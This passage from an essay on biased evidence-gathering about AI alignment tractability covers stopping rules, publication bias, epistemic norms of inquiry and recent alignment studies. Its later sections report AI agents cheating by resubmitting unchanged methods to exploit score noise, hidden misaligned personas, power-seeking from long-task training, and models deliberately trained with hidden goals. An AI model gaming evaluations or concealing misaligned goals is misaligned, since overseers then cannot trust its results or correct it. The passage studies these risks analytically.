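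The experiment doesn't show that the people who waited were irrational. Most of them probably thought they were healthy, and it makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully. Waiting a little longer also takes almost no effort. But if a researcher extends an experiment whenever it is going badly and ends it as soon as it goes well, the final reading will look better than the whole series does.

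### Checking only the bad news

Unequal scrutiny has a similar effect. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), it is widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine information. One explanation they discuss is that people take arguments they agree with at face value and look for faults in the others. A researcher who expects her method to work may examine a failed run for days and never open the logs of a successful one.

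In the example of the hard test, suppose she checks only failures and finds a reason to dismiss 40% of them, although the same faults are just as common in her successes. After a dismissed failure she remains at 0.5. Her expected credence is then

0.30 × 0.833 + 0.42 × 0.357 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.54.

One test therefore adds about four points on average, and a career of such tests could add a lot more.

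Kelly argued in 2008 that each of the researcher's dismissals may still be reasonable. If she finds a real bug in a failed run, the run is weaker evidence, whatever made her look for the bug. According to Salow, Kelly also holds that evidence a person has because of a bias loses its force once the person knows about the bias. So when the researcher learns that she has been checking only failures, she should trust her unchecked successes less, but she doesn't have to ignore the bugs she found.

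Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) goes further and argues that even a rational person can sometimes expect her credence to move in a particular direction. This can happen when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that she can't be sure how she should respond to it. One of his examples is looking for a word that fits a string of letters with gaps. If she finds a word, she knows there is one. If she doesn't, there may be none or she may have missed it, so it is hard to know how much her failure should count.

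Looking for a bug is much like this. Suppose a failed run has a 50% chance of containing a bug, and the researcher finds half of the bugs that exist. If her evidence is unambiguous, a fruitless search should reduce her credence in a bug to one third, and the expected credence is 0.5 as usual. But suppose that a missed bug leaves subtle signs, and that a rational credence in response to them would be 0.6, while a rational credence is one third if there is no bug. She can't tell for certain which response is right. The expected credence is now

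0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.333 ≈ 0.57.

If she searches only failed runs, she can expect to explain away more of them than she should, even without making an obvious mistake about any of them.

Salow, by contrast, shows that deliberate bias is impossible if and only if a person's evidence always settles what her evidence is, which philosophers call an access principle. He finds it absurd that people could bias their inquiries by exploiting failures of access, and takes this to support the principle. Dorst accepts that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Whoever is right, it would help the researcher to search successful runs as carefully as failed ones, because any upward pull from ambiguity would then apply to both.

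### Missing failures and unasked questions

A researcher who reads other people's results has a further problem, because failures are harder to publish. Suppose ten groups run the hard test independently, and only the three that succeed publish their results. All ten results support a credence of 0.67, but a reader who thinks that only three groups tried will have a credence above 0.99. If she knows that failures usually go unpublished, she can try to estimate how many are missing, as the juror allows for the evidence that the prosecutor left out. But she may have no way of knowing how many groups tried.

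This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The seven groups may have moved on because writing up a failure would have taken a month. Each group made a sensible decision for itself, but together these decisions misled the reader.

She might avoid all of these errors by not asking how tractable alignment is, and there is some reason to do so. Syndicate's introduction to its symposium on Thorstad mentions his view that wanting to avoid cognitive clutter can be a reason not to seek more evidence. But *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* warns against treating suspended judgment as a safe default, because it needs justification as much as belief does. Its examples include harmful scepticism about climate change and vaccine safety.

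A researcher biases her beliefs about tractability if she stops reading when the news looks bad, but not if she would refuse to ask whatever the answer was. Suppose she sees a colleague's report titled "Why our method failed" and decides not to open it. The title is already evidence, and her credence that the problem is tractable should fall when she reads it. If she treats the report as though it didn't exist, she keeps a credence that her evidence no longer supports.

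She may also have plenty of evidence that she has never put together. McWilliams, in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists already have to accept some epistemic duties to inquire. When evidence is complex, a person can't proportion her belief to it without reflecting on it, and sometimes this reflection is itself a way of gathering evidence. For example, a researcher with ten years of mixed results can't hold the credence they support until she works out what it is.

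### Whether one-sided evidence-gathering is an epistemic fault

Many evidentialists would find no epistemic fault in a researcher who reads only encouraging reports, as long as she draws the right conclusion from what she has read. Feldman held that whether to gather more evidence is a moral or prudential question. Kelly wrote that reasons to run experiments are instrumental, but that what it is rational to believe after the experiments does not depend on one's goals.

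Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, disagree. They see no deep difference between gathering evidence and responding to it, since working out what a large body of evidence supports can take as much effort as looking something up. They also argue that people can have reason to gather evidence about questions that don't interest them. Taking a stance on a question may itself create a duty to look into it, although other demands will often override that duty.

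Flores and Woodard's main argument comes from how people criticise each other. In their example, Claire gets all her nutrition news from one website that promotes fad diets. She reads there that she should put coconut oil in her coffee, and she believes it without checking anywhere else. In the story, this advice has scientific support, but the website doesn't provide it. People who learned where Claire got her information would trust her less about nutrition, even if they didn't think she had done anything immoral. Flores and Woodard take this loss of trust as a sign that she has violated an epistemic norm. They also cite Nick Hughes's example of Levi, who fears that his football teammates don't like him and unconsciously looks for evidence that they do.

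An evidentialist could reply that people also trust a broken thermometer less, though the thermometer has violated no norm. Flores and Woodard accept that merely knowing less than others is not wrong, and they count a loss of trust as criticism only when it comes with a judgment that the person is at fault. But this restriction makes their argument less decisive, because the evidentialist can agree that Claire is at fault and call the fault practical rather than epistemic.

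The objection about hungry inquirers and sandwiches might seem to apply to Flores and Woodard's view too. They imagine Hank, who works out measurements for an architecture project on an empty stomach. They answer that his colleagues would criticise him for not double-checking, and would have no complaint if he had skipped lunch but asked someone to check his work. This is a better answer than accepting that there are epistemic reasons to eat sandwiches.

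Salow's argument helps show what is wrong with one-sided inquiry. A person who reads only one side can avoid having too high a credence if she allows for how she chose her reading. Claire doesn't allow for this, and Levi can't, because he doesn't realize he is reading selectively. Even someone who does allow for it ends up with less information than she could have had.

Flores and Woodard think that epistemic norms apply to how people gather evidence as well as how they respond to it, which limits how far norms of inquiry can be separated from norms of belief. On their view, a researcher may choose an agenda for the salary, but if she takes a stance on its prospects and avoids its critics, she is epistemically at fault even when her credence fits her evidence. Thorstad would call this a practical mistake. On either view, she should read the critics, and a funder should rely less on her estimate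 until she has.

### Recent evidence on tractability

**Hubinger's estimates.** In late 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In early 2024 he had given three reasons why models might come to have bad goals, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

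| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% | none given |
| Extensive training on long tasks in the real world, which rewards seeking power | 20–25% | none given |

Hubinger lowered the estimate for pre-training because models had become much larger without showing this problem. That is real evidence, but he had already considered the problem unlikely, and he says he never expected most of the difficulty to come from it. He doesn't combine his three estimates, but if we assume for the sake of calculation that the risks are independent and the other two estimates stay the same, the midpoints of his ranges give a combined risk of 37% before the revision and 34% after it.

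The evidence about personas has a selection problem, because researchers can only report the misaligned personas they recognise. Hubinger notes that all those found so far are easy to recognise, for example because the models write out their bad reasoning. Researchers would have seen much the same thing if there were also well-hidden ones, so their observations give little reason to think that hidden misalignment is absent. Hubinger also thinks that researchers have barely encountered the danger from training on long tasks yet, because companies have done so little of that training.

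His estimates of how difficult the problem will turn out to be mainly concern solvability. They bear on timeliness indirectly, because a harder problem takes longer to solve. They don't measure how much one more researcher would add.

Some people hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this idea on ten failures, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

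Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that researchers could already measure. For each failure, they used a model with plenty of room to improve, and they excluded models that scored close to zero because these might lack the necessary ability. These choices make sense for an experiment on whether agents can fix known problems, but they also mean that success was fairly likely even if alignment will prove intractable for more capable systems.

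The reported scores are also the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases them upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would still appear about 8 points better than it was. The results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence, because the agents couldn't use them to choose methods. A check on the models' general abilities was less sensitive, and would usually have missed a drop smaller than 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases.

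The agents themselves sometimes stopped once they got a result they wanted. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would give it a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported method.

The study is good evidence that agents can make progress on failures with clear measurements, so it supports a limited form of solvability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they had no chance to test and improve it. The best of the agents' methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. The marginal value of having people propose such methods may therefore fall, and the marginal value of having them build new tests may rise.

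The study provides much less evidence about whether alignment research will be done in time for dangerous systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that important parts of this research are hard to supervise. Agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people would notice, leaving everyone confident in a system that wasn't aligned. A convincing report from the agents would be likely whether or not they had succeeded, so it would be weak evidence, like success on the easy test. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

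Selection can also make the evidence look worse than it is. Suppose a company cancels a release because the new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The cancellation would probably make the news, while models that passed would get less attention, so a reader who counted headlines would overestimate how often models fail.

Such a case would bear mainly on timeliness. It would be discouraging because it would suggest that the company's methods weren't yet good enough for a model it had wanted to release soon. But the company would have found the problem through testing and acted on it before release, which is encouraging if other companies would do the same. Pessimists can misread an easy failure, just as optimists can misread an easy success. Researchers would expect some failures of this kind whether or not people will eventually solve alignment in time,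 so one case should change their credence only slightly.

### Safeguards

MacCoun (1998) lists four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described. One of them, disinterestedness, requires investigators to put their own biases aside, which is hard for people who, like Levi, don't know they are biased. Another, organised scepticism, makes the scientific community responsible for scrutinising new claims. Like the most useful safeguards, it doesn't depend on each researcher's self-knowledge.

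A researcher can fix a stopping rule before she starts by writing down how many runs she will do, what will count as success and when she will report. This would prevent her from extending only the experiments that are going badly. She can also set a stopping rule for her career, as with the thresholds in the stopping model. But the rule doesn't fix a bad choice of test, and a person who updated correctly on every result wouldn't need it. Its main value is that it makes omissions visible, because readers will ask about the other four runs if she promised five and reports one.

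Chen and colleagues used a version of this in which an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before each run. The system stored the paper so that the agent couldn't revise its reasons after seeing the score, but this doesn't remove the upward bias from reporting the best of 150 attempts.

Before a test, a researcher should also write down the probability of success if alignment is tractable and the probability if it isn't. These two numbers determine how much a success should change her belief about tractability. If she waits until after a success, she will be tempted to say that success was unlikely all along.

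People outside the project can make these forecasts with less at stake. Even a single forecast of the chance of success is useful, because it limits how much a success should raise confidence. If a test has an 85% chance of succeeding, a success can't justify raising a credence of 0.5 above 0.5 / 0.85, or about 0.59, however impressive the result looks. But outsiders depend on the project for information about the test, and some will have reputations as optimists or pessimists to protect. A funder could ask several of them and track whose forecasts are accurate.

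Records of failed and abandoned work address the problem in the example of the ten groups, where a complete record would have lowered the reader's confidence from over 0.99 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues could analyse all 1,601 attempts because their software logged each one. Human researchers would have to record more of their work by hand, and some would be reluctant to publicise their failures. A few lines on what the researcher tried, what happened and why she stopped would often be enough. Publishing some failures could also help people misuse AI, so a record might have to remain private or omit details.

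These safeguards cannot make an easy test harder. For harder tests, Hubinger recommends "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned so that they can study the problem and check whether their methods find and fix it. He wants to use them to study the danger of training on long tasks before it appears in practice. A method that exposes a hidden goal in such a model has passed a harder test than one that stops a chatbot from flattering people. But researchers know which goal they planted, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find. Before running the test, they should therefore estimate how often the method would find a planted goal even if it would miss one that arose by accident.
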